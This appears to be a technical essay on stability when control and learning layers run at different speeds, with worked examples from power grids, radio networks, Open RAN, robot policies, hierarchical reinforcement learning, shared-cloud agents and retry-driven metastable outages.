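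In the continuous version of the power example, h(r) = r, the reduced system is dr/dt = −b·r, and ε = b/a. Oscillation begins when ε exceeds 1/4.

*Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) gives the example of a two-link robot arm with an electric motor at its first joint. The planner controls the arm using a model of the joints' angles and speeds that ignores the current in the motor. Here ε is the motor's inductance, which determines how quickly the current responds to the voltage. If the voltage V and the joint speed ω stay fixed, the current converges to (V − K·ω)/R, where K is a constant of the motor and R is its resistance. It always converges because R is positive, so the fast part meets its condition. The planner also stops its calculations early to save time. The paper treats these unfinished calculations as another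 dynamic process and proves that the arm, motor and planner settle together if the planner samples the arm often enough.

The theorem guarantees that a safe ε* exists, but not that it is large enough to be useful. *Stability of DC Microgrids with Nested Nonlinear Control Frameworks* (Skaga, Sadabadi and Bergna-Diaz, 2025) describes its own separation requirement as conservative. It studies small direct-current grids in which an inner loop controls each generator's voltage and an outer loop coordinates how the generators share the current. Unusually, the outer loop is the faster one, which the theory allows because it only requires the speeds to differ. But the proof also requires a permanent "leakage" term that pulls each inner controller back towards a preset value, so the generators share the current only approximately as intended.

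A system that eventually settles may still swing widely first. Bakker (2025), in *Multi-Agent, Multi-Scale Systems with the Koopman Operator*, fitted a learned model to two simulated agents and found that, by several measures, the coupled pair could amplify a disturbance more than either agent alone.

### A radio network that kept disconnecting itself

Kawadia and Kumar simulated a radio network with two nested, hand-written loops, and deliberately ran the outer one more slowly. Every 15 seconds, the inner loop compared each radio's number of direct neighbours with a target. It raised the radio's power by one level if there were too few and lowered it by one level if there were too many. Every 90 seconds, the outer loop changed the target. If the network's throughput had risen since the last change, it repeated that change, and if throughput had fallen, it made the opposite change. If throughput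 was zero, it treated the network as disconnected and raised the target by one.

The network had 23 radios in a square with 500-metre sides, and one data connection. The radios started at the lowest power with a target of two neighbours, and no data got through. The outer loop raised the target until the network was connected. Throughput grew for a while, then fell as the stronger signals interfered with one another. The outer loop then lowered the target, and the network became disconnected again. The network kept switching between connected and disconnected, and average throughput was poor.

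This can happen even if the inner loop is infinitely fast. As a simplified example, suppose a target of 3 neighbours gives no throughput, 4 gives 250 kilobits per second and 5 gives 180. Starting from 3, the outer loop moves to 4. Throughput rises, so the loop moves on to 5. Throughput falls, so the loop goes back to 4. Throughput rises after this downward move, so the loop moves down again, to 3, and the network disconnects. The cycle 4, 5, 4, 3 repeats forever. Throughput averages 170 kilobits per second, whereas a constant target of 4 would give 250.

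Separating the loops' speeds could not prevent this because the reduced system has no resting point. The outer rule always makes another change, and the best setting is close to ones that disconnect the network. Running the outer rule every 90 minutes would only make each disconnection last longer. A rule that kept track of which targets had disconnected the network would help at any speed.

The inner loop may also have failed to settle. If one power level gives a radio 3 neighbours, the next gives 6 and the target is 4, the radio switches between the two levels every 15 seconds. Even without this switching, going from the lowest of the five levels to the highest takes four moves, or 60 of the 90 seconds between changes of target. Routing and the data connection then need their own time to adjust before throughput reflects the new target, and comparing 15 seconds with 90 leaves out these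 delays.

Kawadia and Kumar describe the scenario as contrived. They had a good reason to include the outer loop, because the inner loop alone could have left the network permanently disconnected.

### Power grids, from seconds to hours

The electricity grid is a large system built on timescale separation, and its controllers are mostly hand-written. All generators in a connected grid turn in step, at 50 or 60 cycles a second, and this frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes the control layers that respond.

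| Layer | Typical timescale | Response to a sudden shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia (physics, not a controller) | Immediate | The heavy rotors of the generators give up energy and slow down |
| Primary control | Seconds | Each generator raises its own output, which stops the fall in frequency |
| Secondary control | Tens of seconds to minutes | Each region adjusts its generators to restore the frequency and its planned trade with other regions |
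| Dispatch | 5 minutes to an hour | Operators reassign output among generators at the lowest cost |

Primary control leaves the frequency slightly too low, because each generator raises its output only in proportion to the drop. Secondary control removes the remaining error. Each region calculates

area control error = (actual exports − planned exports) + B·(frequency − normal frequency),

and keeps adjusting its generators until this reaches zero.

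The constant B, if chosen correctly, keeps the regions from interfering with one another. Suppose two identical regions share a grid and demand in the first rises by 50 megawatts. Primary control responds equally in both, so each supplies 25 megawatts more and the second region exports 25 more than planned. The frequency has dropped, so the frequency term is negative, and each region sets B to make its size match the region's own primary response of 25. The first region's error is then −25 − 25 = −50, and the second's is 25 − 25 = 0. Only the first region's secondary control acts, and it adds the 50 megawatts needed. With other values of B, the regions' secondary loops become coupled.

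In a simulation by Dall'Anese and colleagues, B was 20% too high in one region and 10% too low in the other, but all the errors still went to zero. The reduced model, which assumes that primary control settles instantly, closely matched the full model after the first few moments.

Secondary control traditionally takes about 100 seconds to act, much longer than primary control. Singular perturbation theory then guarantees stability whenever secondary control is slow enough, and its designers need hardly any information about how individual generators respond. A generator that behaves a little differently from its specification also will not disrupt the slower layers.

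### What compresses the timescales

Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters without a heavy rotor. Inverters can change their output much faster than a steam turbine can. As they replace conventional generators, the grid may lose inertia, so the frequency falls faster and primary control has less time to act. If secondary control used the inverters' full speed, it would no longer be slow enough for its stability proof to hold.

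A solar plant's control loop may be slower than its hardware. A central controller measures the whole plant's output and sends commands to many inverters. In plants cited by Dall'Anese and colleagues, the controllers took readings every 60 to 1,000 milliseconds, and commands took another 9 to 750 milliseconds to arrive. These delays are inside the primary loop, where they can destabilise an otherwise stable plant.

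Demand from large data centres narrows the gap. Their consumption can change quickly and unpredictably with the computing work, so a dispatch plan calculated 15 minutes ago may no longer suit the load. Operators could also pay data centres to adjust their consumption as part of secondary control. The admission, scheduling and power controllers of an AI service would then be part of one of the grid's loops. A data centre might at first cut its consumption by postponing jobs, but later be unable to sustain the cut without missing their deadlines. A fixed share in secondary control does not account for how the data centre's response would change with the length of the cut.

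All of this concerns frequency. Voltage, which was central to the 2025 Iberian blackout, has separate controllers.

### Using a better model instead of waiting

A slow controller waits because it has no model of what the fast one is about to do. If it had one, it could act at once. In the power example with a = 0.2, suppose the outer controller knows the fast rule exactly. It measures x and immediately sets r = −4x. The fast loop then moves to

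x' = x + 0.2·(−4x − x) = 0,

which corrects the whole error in one step. The separated design with b = 0.05 needs dozens of steps.

But if an update doubles the speed of the fast loop to a = 0.4, the same instruction gives x' = −x, and the pair oscillates forever. At any higher speed, it diverges. The separated design would instead work more smoothly after such an update, because its fast loop would settle sooner. The model-based design is much quicker, but it has to be corrected whenever the other controller changes.

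Dall'Anese and colleagues propose such a design for inverters. A computer runs a model of the grid alongside the real one. If the measured frequency falls below the model's prediction, demand has probably risen. The controller estimates the increase from the size of the mismatch and signals the inverters to supply that amount. If the model is exact, the estimation error shrinks at a rate the designer can choose, whatever the inverters are doing, so the loop can run as fast as primary control. In a simulation of New England's grid, the controller quickly returned the frequency to normal after a disturbance. Traditional secondary control would still shift the supply back to large generators over the following minutes.

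The design has several drawbacks. It needs a model of how the whole grid responds in the first seconds, which secondary control does not need. It also needs at least as many measurements as there are separate loads to estimate, although one frequency reading may be enough if all the demand in a region can be treated as one load. It assumes the disturbance is a single step that then stays constant, which suits a sudden change better than a data centre whose demand keeps changing. The stability proof covers only the case where the model is correct.

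Another of their designs merges secondary control with dispatch, so that one controller continuously restores the frequency and reduces cost. Neighbouring regions coordinate by exchanging prices, much as layers do in the network theory of Chiang and colleagues. A one-hour simulation of a grid with three AI data centres compared this design with the traditional layers, which revised their dispatch every 15 minutes. With the merged design, the typical frequency deviation fell from 144 to 93 thousandths of a hertz. The excess cost, relative to a plan made with full knowledge of the future, fell from $289 to $90. Both systems had the same response time, so the gain came from not following an outdated dispatch plan.

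However, the merged controller runs the power lines right at their limits, so every small error overloads a line. The traditional system was less economical but happened to leave some spare capacity. When the researchers set the merged controller to stay 10% below the limits, overloads came to 4.2 megawatt-hours, against 9.4 for the traditional system, and the excess cost rose to $171. Both figures are still clearly better than the traditional system's, though only in simulation. The merged controller must also remain slower than primary control, so it removes only one of the two separations in speed. Proofs that cover communication delays and changing loads are still an open problem.

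### Speed bands in Open RAN

In Open RAN, xApps act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, rApps act every second or slower, and functions inside the base station, such as scheduling, run faster than both. This resembles the grid's hierarchy, but the bands touch. An rApp that acts every 1.1 seconds and an xApp that acts every 0.9 seconds are in different layers but run at almost the same speed. Two xApps may run at exactly the same speed.

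How often a loop acts is also a poor guide to how quickly it settles. An xApp that acts once a second and closes 20% of the remaining gap each time needs 14 seconds to close 95% of the gap. If an rApp revises the target every 5 seconds, the xApp will be only two-thirds of the way there at the first revision. If the rApp responds as though its last instruction was too weak, it will issue a stronger one, and the network will overshoot.

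Measuring a learned xApp's settling time requires changing its target under various traffic conditions and timing the response. Retraining can change the settling time, and the agent's learning speed adds another timescale. Vendors who want their xApps to work under another company's rApp could publish measured settling times and how often the xApps act.

### Slow instructions for a fast robot

Some robots now have learned models in both a slow and a fast layer. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, works out what an instruction means in the current scene. A smaller action policy turns that interpretation into movements. In the simplest design, the models run one after the other, so their delays add up. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a total delay of 103 milliseconds with a vision-language model of 0.8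 billion parameters and 243 milliseconds with one of 8 billion. The larger model cut the rate of new commands from 9.7 to 4.1 a second.

Designers can avoid this by letting the models run independently. The action policy uses fresh camera images and the latest message from the slow model, however old that message is. Wang and colleagues' version updates its movements 20 times a second with either size of model. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot whose slow model runs 1 to 3 times a second and whose fast policy runs 25 to 30 times a second.

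The fast policy now has to combine a current image with a message about the past. In *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026) measured how much harm this does. They trained four versions of the same system to control a simulated robot arm on LIBERO, a standard set of manipulation tasks, varying only how old the slow model's messages could be during training. They then slowed the messages down. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 500 attempts that succeeded.

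| Oldest message in training | Always current | 5 messages a second | 2.5 a second | 1 a second | 1 every 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always current | 81.8 | 63.0 | 23.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 8 steps | 79.5 | 81.5 | 56.8 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| 40 steps | 85.2 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| 80 steps | 81.0 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 86.5 |

When trained without old messages, the robot went from succeeding four times in five to almost never. Its action policy received fresh images throughout, so it had enough information to detect that the scene had changed. But it had apparently learned to treat the slow model's messages as current, because in training they always were. Training with messages up to 40 steps old almost eliminated the problem without changing the system's structure.

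Unlike the oscillation in the power example, where a slower outer loop was always safer, this failure came from a slower outer layer, which was disastrous. Singular perturbation theory assumes that the slow layer's output hardly changes while the fast layer settles, but a message that describes a moving scene is soon wrong. A learned policy can also work over only a narrow range of message rates. The version trained on messages up to 8 steps old coped with 5 messages a second but failed at 1. An operator who installed a larger vision-language model, or ran it on a busier processor, could slow the messages enough to make such a policy fail without changing the policy itself.

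One remedy is to send only slow-changing information through the slow layer. *Leap-VLA* (2026) leaves the robot's own position out of the slow model's input, because a stored copy would be wrong as soon as the robot moved. The fast loop reads the position directly. The slow model runs on a timer and also whenever the image changes sharply, the gripper opens or closes, or the robot starts a new part of the task.

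Old messages have a much smaller effect when delays are shorter. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the slow model took 53 to 193 milliseconds. Running the layers independently did not by itself improve the success rate, which was equal to or up to 2.7 percentage points below that of running them one after the other, depending on model size. Training on old messages then added 3.2 to 7.2 points. Each figure comes from only 250 attempts, so chance could explain differences of several points, but the training helped at all four model sizes.

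On a real humanoid, the researchers' new system completed 23 of 24 pick-and-place tasks, compared with 16 of 24 for the older design. They attribute the gap to how each design times the robot's movements. The action policy plans a short sequence of movements at a time, and the robot blends each new sequence with the previous one. The older design assumed a fixed interval between sequences, so when the real interval differed, the sequences were misaligned and the hand jerked. The new system measures the interval and shifts each sequence to match.

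Independent layers help more when something moves. When Dey and colleagues shifted an object by 5 centimetres just before the robot reached it, their system succeeded in 51.5% of attempts, compared with 9.5% for a conventional design of the same size. When they knocked a rolling object off course, the figures were 44.7% and 12.7%. Their action policy also has its own camera input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

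At the other extreme, the slow model can stay out of the loop unless a check fails. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect language models to robots, found that robots running code written beforehand took 31 to 35 seconds per attempt, while robots that waited for a vision-language model during the task took 43 to 327 seconds. The prewritten code checks the camera and gripper itself, and calls the model only when one of those checks fails.

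A faster loop is not always better. *Fast-in-Slow* (2025) compared robots whose fast part ran one to eight times as often as the slow part, and four times worked best. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) varied how many actions a robot carried out before looking again. One widely used policy, π0.5, succeeded in 74.1% of ordinary tasks when it looked after every 2 actions and 80.0% when it looked after every 8. When the scene changed during the task, the figures were 61.1% and 67.2%. Looking more often lowered success in both conditions and did not reduce the loss caused by a changing scene, which stayed at about 13 points.

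## Agents that keep learning while other layers change

A trained agent has learned what its actions lead to, which partly depends on what other agents do. When an agent in another layer updates, what the first agent learned can become inaccurate. Researchers use the term "non-stationarity" for changes in the environment an agent learns from, which are caused here by other agents that are also learning.

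Suppose the router in the AI service chooses between machines A and B. A request takes 3 seconds on B. On A, it takes 2 seconds at full speed, or 4 seconds when the power controller has slowed the machine. The power controller has slowed A 10% of the time, so the router has learned that A takes 2.2 seconds on average, and it chooses A. Then the power controller's team retrains the controller, which now slows A 60% of the time. The average on A rises to 3.2 seconds, and B becomes the better choice, although the machines and the requests haven't changed.

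In symbols, the router learns how likely each next state s' is after its own action a in state s:

P(s' | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s' | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the power controller's possible actions b, and π is the power controller's policy. The last factor describes the machines and stays constant. The left-hand side, which is all the router can observe, changes whenever π does.

Stored experience makes the error last longer. If the router averages its last 10,000 requests on A, that average passes 3 seconds only after 8,000 new requests. By then the power controller may have changed again, perhaps in response to the router.

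An agent frozen after training doesn't adjust to the other agents, so its rule becomes outdated when they change. An agent that learns in deployment can correct its rule, but every correction changes the environment for its neighbours. Periodic retraining can make the agents' repeated adjustments to each other worse, even though it leaves them frozen most of the time.

### Two agents that chase each other

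Let x be the extra traffic that the router sends to A, compared with an even split, and let y be how much more the power controller slows A than B. When A is slow, the router moves traffic away from it. When A is busy, the power controller slows it further. Each agent also has a weak pull c back towards zero. One update of each agent gives

x' = x − h(y + cx)

y' = y + h(x − cy),

where h is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Let c = 0.05. If either agent is frozen, the other settles. But when both learn with h = 0.2, they move further and further from the balanced point where x and y are zero. With h = 0.05 they approach it.

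Plotting the two settings as a point on a plane, with the balanced point at the centre, explains the difference. The terms −hy and +hx move the point in a straight step at a right angle to the line joining it to the centre, so it always lands outside the circle it was on. By Pythagoras, its distance from the centre grows by a factor of √(1 + h²), an increase of about h²/2 as a fraction of that distance. The terms with c pull the point straight inwards by a fraction hc of the distance.

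At a learning rate of h = 0.2, each update moves the point 2% outwards and 1% inwards, so it spirals outwards and ends each full turn about 37% further from the centre. Cutting the rate to a quarter, h = 0.05, cuts the inward pull to a quarter (0.25%) but the outward drift to a sixteenth (0.125%), so the point spirals inwards. The two effects balance at about h = 2c, which is 0.1. Two equal learners settle fastest here at a rate of almost exactly 0.05, but they still need about 555 updates to halve their distance from the centre.

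Now suppose the teams freeze both agents during operation and retrain them in turn, each until it stops improving. If y is 1, the router's best setting is x = −20. The power controller's team then retrains against that setting and arrives at y = −400. Real settings have limits, so they would jump between extremes instead of growing forever. Each new version would pass a test against the other agent's current version, but the settings would keep swinging, over months instead of minutes.

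Retraining an agent to completion in effect moves it all the way to its new best setting in one step. If each team moved its agent less than about 9.5% of the way, the two agents would settle. Limiting how much each release differs from the last could therefore help more than improving the training run.

### Letting one agent learn more slowly

The teams could also slow only one agent. If the router keeps its learning rate of 0.2, the pair settles if the power controller's rate is below about 0.066. With the power controller's rate at 0.02, the pair halves its distance from the centre in about 200 updates, much faster than when both agents use 0.05.

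This is the idea behind two-timescale learning, for which the mathematician Vivek Borkar worked out the standard conditions in the 1990s. It resembles singular perturbation, except that the quantities that move at different speeds are the agents' decision rules. Let u be the parameters of the fast learner and w those of the slow one:

u(k+1) = u(k) + α(k)·[f(u(k), w(k)) + noise]

w(k+1) = w(k) + β(k)·[g(u(k), w(k)) + noise].

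The step sizes α and β have to shrink over time, but not too quickly. Each must have an infinite sum, so that the learners can reach any point however far away, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise averages out. The ratio β(k)/α(k) must also go to zero, so that the slow learner's steps eventually become negligible compared with the fast learner's. The choice α(k) = 1/k^0.6 and β(k) = 1/k meets all these conditions.

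The theorem then states that the pair converges with probability 1, provided that

- f and g have no jumps or infinitely steep slopes;
- the noise has an average of zero, whatever happened before, and a limited variance;
- the parameters stay bounded;
- for every fixed w, the fast learner would converge to a single point from any start, and this point moves smoothly as w changes;
- the slow learner, if the fast one were always at that point, would converge to a single point too.

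Deep neural networks seldom meet the conditions on this list. The same network can end up with different parameters depending on where training starts, so the fast learner has no single point to converge to, and a small change in w can make its best response jump. The common ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope jumps at zero. Shrinking step sizes also work poorly in deployment, because an agent whose steps go to zero eventually stops adapting to new traffic.

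Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't specify how slow the slower agent must be, and neither does singular perturbation theory. In the example, the pair avoids oscillation altogether only if the power controller's rate is below 0.000125, which is 1/1,600 of the router's rate. The power controller has to be this slow because the router needs about 100 updates to adapt and its response is 20 times as large as the change that caused it.

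Labbaf Khaniki, Taroodi and Safizadeh (2025) base a two-layer controller on Borkar's method in *A Novel Multi-Timescale Stability-Preserving Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Controller Framework for Adaptive Control*. A high-level policy sets the strategy every 10 to 100 steps and learns slowly, while a low-level policy acts at every step and learns quickly. Training also produces a Lyapunov function, whose value is zero at the target and grows with distance from it. Training penalises the policies when this value is likely to rise. They conclude in their stability theorem that the system's average squared distance from the target stays bounded.

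But the proof covers only the final policies, after learning has converged. It guarantees nothing about the machine while the policies are still changing, which is when a guarantee matters most for an adaptive controller. It also assumes that the system keeps returning to a bounded region under any policy with some exploration noise, which is already close to the conclusion. The proof requires a smooth Lyapunov function, but the implementation builds it from ReLU units, which are not smooth.

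The published step sizes satisfy Borkar's conditions, but they are tiny. The high-level policy's step size is 0.0001/(1+k), and the training method caps the size of each gradient at 1. If k counts updates, as it does in the paper's equations, a million updates could move the high-level parameters by at most 0.0014 in total.

In simulations of a chaotic eight-variable system and a five-joint robot arm, the controller accumulated 42% less error than a version whose layers all learned at the same speed. This supports using different learning speeds on these two tasks, although the theorem does little to explain the result.

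*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) proves more about a simpler system. Both layers use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for every action in every state. Manenti and Iannelli show that both tables stay finite and converge even though each layer's environment depends on the other's policy. An earlier proof avoided this mutual dependence by making the lower layer's problem independent of the upper layer. The new proof requires a finite number of states and actions, policies that change smoothly with the tables, and data from the current policies. The limit can be interpreted as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither layer gains by changing its policy alone, so it could still be a trap like the one with the 10-second task.

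### A high-level policy on top of a changing one

An agent that may learn only from data collected with its current policies has to throw away most of its experience. Much of the research on hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a high-level policy sets goals and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach them, is about how to reuse old data. The low-level policy is part of the high-level policy's environment, so the same goal leads to different results as the low-level policy improves.

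In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a well-known solution, HIRO, on a simulated four-legged robot. At regular intervals, the high-level policy sets a goal for how the robot's position and posture should change. The low-level policy earns more reward the closer it gets to that goal, and the high-level policy earns the reward for the task itself.

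Suppose that early in training the high-level policy asks for a move of 3 metres, and the clumsy low-level policy manages 1. The stored record links a request for 3 metres with a move of 1. Once the low-level policy can move 3 metres on request, this record is misleading. HIRO therefore relabels the goal before it reuses the record:

1. It collects ten candidate goals: the original one, the change the robot actually achieved, and eight random goals near the achieved one.
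2. For each candidate, it calculates what the current low-level policy would do in the recorded states.
3. It replaces the recorded goal with the candidate that gives the smallest Σ‖a − μ(s, g)‖², where a is the recorded action in state s and μ(s, g) is the action the current policy would take for goal g.

In the example, the new label would be about 1 metre, and the record is accurate again.

HIRO reached the end of a maze in 99% of attempts. It succeeded 92% of the time when the robot had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when the robot had to push a block into a gap to cross it. Without relabelling, the system did quite well on the easier tasks, but relabelling helped significantly on the two with blocks.

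Nachum and colleagues also tried removing the non-stationarity completely by training the low-level policy first and then freezing it. This beat HIRO on the simplest task, collecting apples and avoiding bombs, which suggests that relabelling only partly corrects the problem. Freezing did worse on the harder navigation tasks, which need different movements at different stages, because a frozen policy cannot learn a new movement when the robot reaches a new part of the course. Moonshot accepted the same limitation when it kept its sub-agents fixed while training an orchestrator.

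An alternative, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), relabels each goal as the state the robot reached, as if the low-level policy had achieved its assigned goal. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) argues that these labels fit the old low-level policy rather than the current one. The labels also hide failures, so the high-level policy may keep setting impossible goals. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021), which adds a deadline to each goal, therefore leaves some failures in the data, even though this brings back some non-stationarity.

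*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) argues that neither method fully solves the problem. HAC's correction is valid only if the high-level reward doesn't depend on the path the low-level policy takes. HIRO's relabelled record gives information about the new goal, but not about the current value of the original goal. The paper proposes learning from the recorded low-level action instead, because a given action has the same physical result however much the policies change.

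Other researchers try to make the low level more predictable. *S3* (2026) gives the high-level policy extra reward for choosing goals that the low-level policy can carry out reliably. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a low level that does not learn, and proves that this makes the high-level problem stationary. However, several high-level agents learn at the same time, so each agent's environment can still change as the others learn.

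HIRO's relabelling also needs a copy of the current low-level policy and a record of the low-level actions. A company that trains both layers has these, but a vendor whose rApp runs above another company's xApp probably doesn't. That vendor would have to discard old data or wait for new data after every xApp update.

### Learning agents in a shared cloud

The clearest measurements of non-stationarity in a working computer system come from serverless computing, in which customers upload small programs called functions and the cloud provider decides how much hardware each one gets. In *SIMPPO*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2022) gave each function a learned agent that set the function's share of processor time, memory limit and number of running copies. The agents all work in one layer, but they affect each other because their functions share machines.

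Processor shares are relative, so the effect of one agent's change depends on what the other agents do. Suppose two agents each control a function with 512 shares, so each function gets half the processor. If the first agent adds 256 shares and nothing else changes, its function gets 60%. If the second agent adds 512 at the same moment, the first function gets only 43%. The first agent may then learn that adding shares reduces its function's processor time, which is true only while the second agent behaves this way.

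The researchers first trained 12 agents, each alone on the test cluster. Every agent learned a stable policy after about 300 rounds of training. The researchers then froze the agents and ran all 12 together. The 99th-percentile latency rose to between 2.2 and 4.8 times its earlier level, depending on the function.

Sharing hardware must account for some of this increase, but probably not much. In another test with 27 functions, sharing lengthened the same delay by only 27% to 33% under a hand-written controller. The learned agents had done better than this controller when each function ran alone, so most of their performance loss seems to come from policies trained without other functions on the same hardware.

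Training the 12 agents together, with no information about one another, did not solve the problem. The paper shows the training curve for only one agent, which earned 55.9% less reward than when it trained alone. None of the functions tested reached a stable policy within the same amount of training.

The researchers' remedy, SIMPPO, gives each agent a summary of all the others, including their total resources, latest changes and average performance. During training, the agent uses this summary to estimate future reward. Each agent's reward is the average over all the agents. With 27 functions, delays were at most 9.2% longer than when each agent had the cluster to itself. The summary stays the same size however many agents there are, so the provider can add an agent without rebuilding the others.

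Agents that keep learning still have to relearn when the functions around them change. Adding five functions to the original 12 cut the average reward by 16.6%, and recovery took about 300 rounds, or 1.2 hours. Part of that drop came from the new agents, which were untrained and lowered the average. Removing functions is a cleaner test because it adds no untrained agents and frees hardware. In a larger cluster, removal still cut the average reward by 3% to 16%, which means the remaining agents had adapted to functions that were no longer there.

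Each change has less effect in a larger group. Adding two functions lowered the reward by 17.9% in a group of five but by only 5.9% in a group of 110, and the larger group recovered in about half as many rounds. On a busy cloud, though, customers may add and remove functions so often that the agents never finish relearning.

Later systems also train agents together. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Elastic Cloud Resource Scaling* (Fang and Gao, 2025) trains cloud-scaling agents centrally and then lets each act by itself. *Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Resource Allocation in Cloud-Native Stream Processing* (Awine and Liu, 2026) applies multi-agent learning to programs that pass data to one another, because single-agent schedulers often miss those links. All of this work assumes that one operator can train every agent and choose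 its reward.

### Learned and reactive agents under delayed regulation

Learning doesn't always make a coupled system less stable. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) simulates a population of agents under a regulator that acts on old information. The paper is about institutions such as content moderators and financial supervisors, but customers' agents under a slow cloud-wide controller have a similar structure.

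The paper starts with a simple model. Let x be the share of agents that behave riskily. Risky behaviour brings an advantage a but also a punishment C, which the regulator imposes with a probability p that rises with the share it observed Δ time units ago:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·[a − C·p(x(t − Δ))].

Near the balance point, a small deviation v follows dv/dt = −b·v(t − Δ), where Δ is the delay and b is the combined strength of the regulator's and the agents' responses. The deviation dies out only if b·Δ is below π/2, so a longer delay requires a weaker response, as with the autoscaler that had old readings. Above that limit, the population swings back and forth by a bounded amount.

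In the full simulation, 240 agents on a network choose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour at each of 500 steps. More radical behaviour brings a higher reward, but also a larger penalty if the regulator punishes it. Itkin compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents choose at random with constant probabilities. Reactive agents follow a hand-written rule that depends only on the latest alarm signal, which is already old. The third kind uses Q-learning. A run counts as a "runaway" if more than 40% of the agents are radical at any time in its second half. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs that were runaways.

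| Delay (steps) | Fixed | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 18 |
| 8 | 0 | 96 | 32 |
| 14 | 0 | 96 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 96 | 66 |

The fixed agents are safe because they do not respond to the alarm, so there is no feedback loop to destabilise. The reactive agents are stable when the alarm is immediate, but when it is delayed they all turn radical during the same quiet period and retreat when the punishment arrives.

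The learned agents did better than the reactive ones at every nonzero delay tested. Itkin attributes this to memory. Each new result changes a Q-learning agent's estimate by only a tenth of the error, so its estimates still reflect earlier punishments when the alarm is quiet. In control terms, learning lowered the gain of the loop. The agents also choose randomly 8% of the time, and each learns from its own punishments, which probably makes them less likely to move together. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of memory, random choice and individual learning.

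Memory only partly protects against runaways, since two-thirds of the runs with learned agents still ran away at the longest delay. Without any delay, the learned agents were the least stable of the three kinds. The rates depend on how a runaway is defined. At a delay of 20 steps, the rate for reactive agents is 100% with a threshold of 30% radical agents and 64% with a threshold of 50%, but the order of the three kinds stays the same.

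The simulation mainly tests delay, and only partly tests non-stationarity. The learned agents' behaviour had largely settled after 100 to 200 steps, so the later swings come mostly from settled policies reacting to old information. The regulator also followed a fixed rule. In a smaller experiment with a delay of 6 steps, Itkin let the regulator learn as well. Runaways fell from 32% to 20% of runs, while milder oscillations rose from 32% to 40%. With 50 runs of each kind, chance could explain these differences.

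## How a small disturbance becomes a lasting failure

Many of the failures described so far end when their cause does. If the power controller stops slowing a machine, for example, the router's estimates eventually become accurate again. Sometimes, however, the layers keep one another in a bad state after the original disturbance has ended. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls these metastable failures. Each has a trigger, such as a short surge in traffic, and a sustaining effect, a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger is over.

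Brooker (2021) recommended the paper to anyone who runs large computer systems but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers, hospital managers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

### Retries that keep a service overloaded

Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and receives 80. It answers them in order of arrival. A user's software abandons a request after 10 seconds and sends it again, at most twice. The service cannot detect that the old request has been abandoned, so it still processes it.

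If the service freezes for 5 seconds, 400 requests pile up. Nobody waits more than 5 seconds, so nobody retries. The service can handle 20 more requests a second than it receives, so it clears the queue in 20 seconds.

Now suppose the service freezes for 15 seconds. By the end, the queue holds 1,200 new requests and 400 retries, and every one of them will reach the front after its sender has stopped waiting. When the freeze ends, the service works at full speed but produces no useful answers, so each request arrives three times. This raises the load to 240 a second, and the queue grows by 140 a second. The service never recovers by itself, even though demand from users is no higher than before the freeze.

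Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a condition that rules out such a failure:

normal load < normal capacity / (w₁ · w₂),

where w₁ is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and w₂ is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. Here w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 1, so the service is safe below 33 requests a second. Between 33 and 100 it is "vulnerable", which means that it runs normally until a large enough trigger comes along. A vulnerable system still recovers if the trigger ends before the amplification reaches capacity divided by load, which is 1.25 in this case.

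Retries multiply across layers, which makes the condition much stricter. If the users' software and the router each retry twice, which each team might consider modest, a machine may receive the same request 3 × 3 = 9 times, and the safe load falls to 11 requests a second. With a third layer that does the same, it falls below 4.

Restarting the service to empty the queue doesn't solve the problem either. For the next 10 seconds, users whose requests were lost keep resending them, so 240 requests a second still arrive. The new queue passes 1,000 after about 7 seconds, and the service is stuck again. The operator also has to limit how many requests enter. A permanent limit of 500 waiting requests would have prevented the failure, because no accepted request would wait more than 5 seconds while the service is running.

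### What sustains real outages

Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports and added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. The most common duration was 4 to 10 hours, and one outage lasted over three days. In more than half of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. The survey is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't reliably establish how often, because companies publish reports mainly on severe outages and the reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use judgement.

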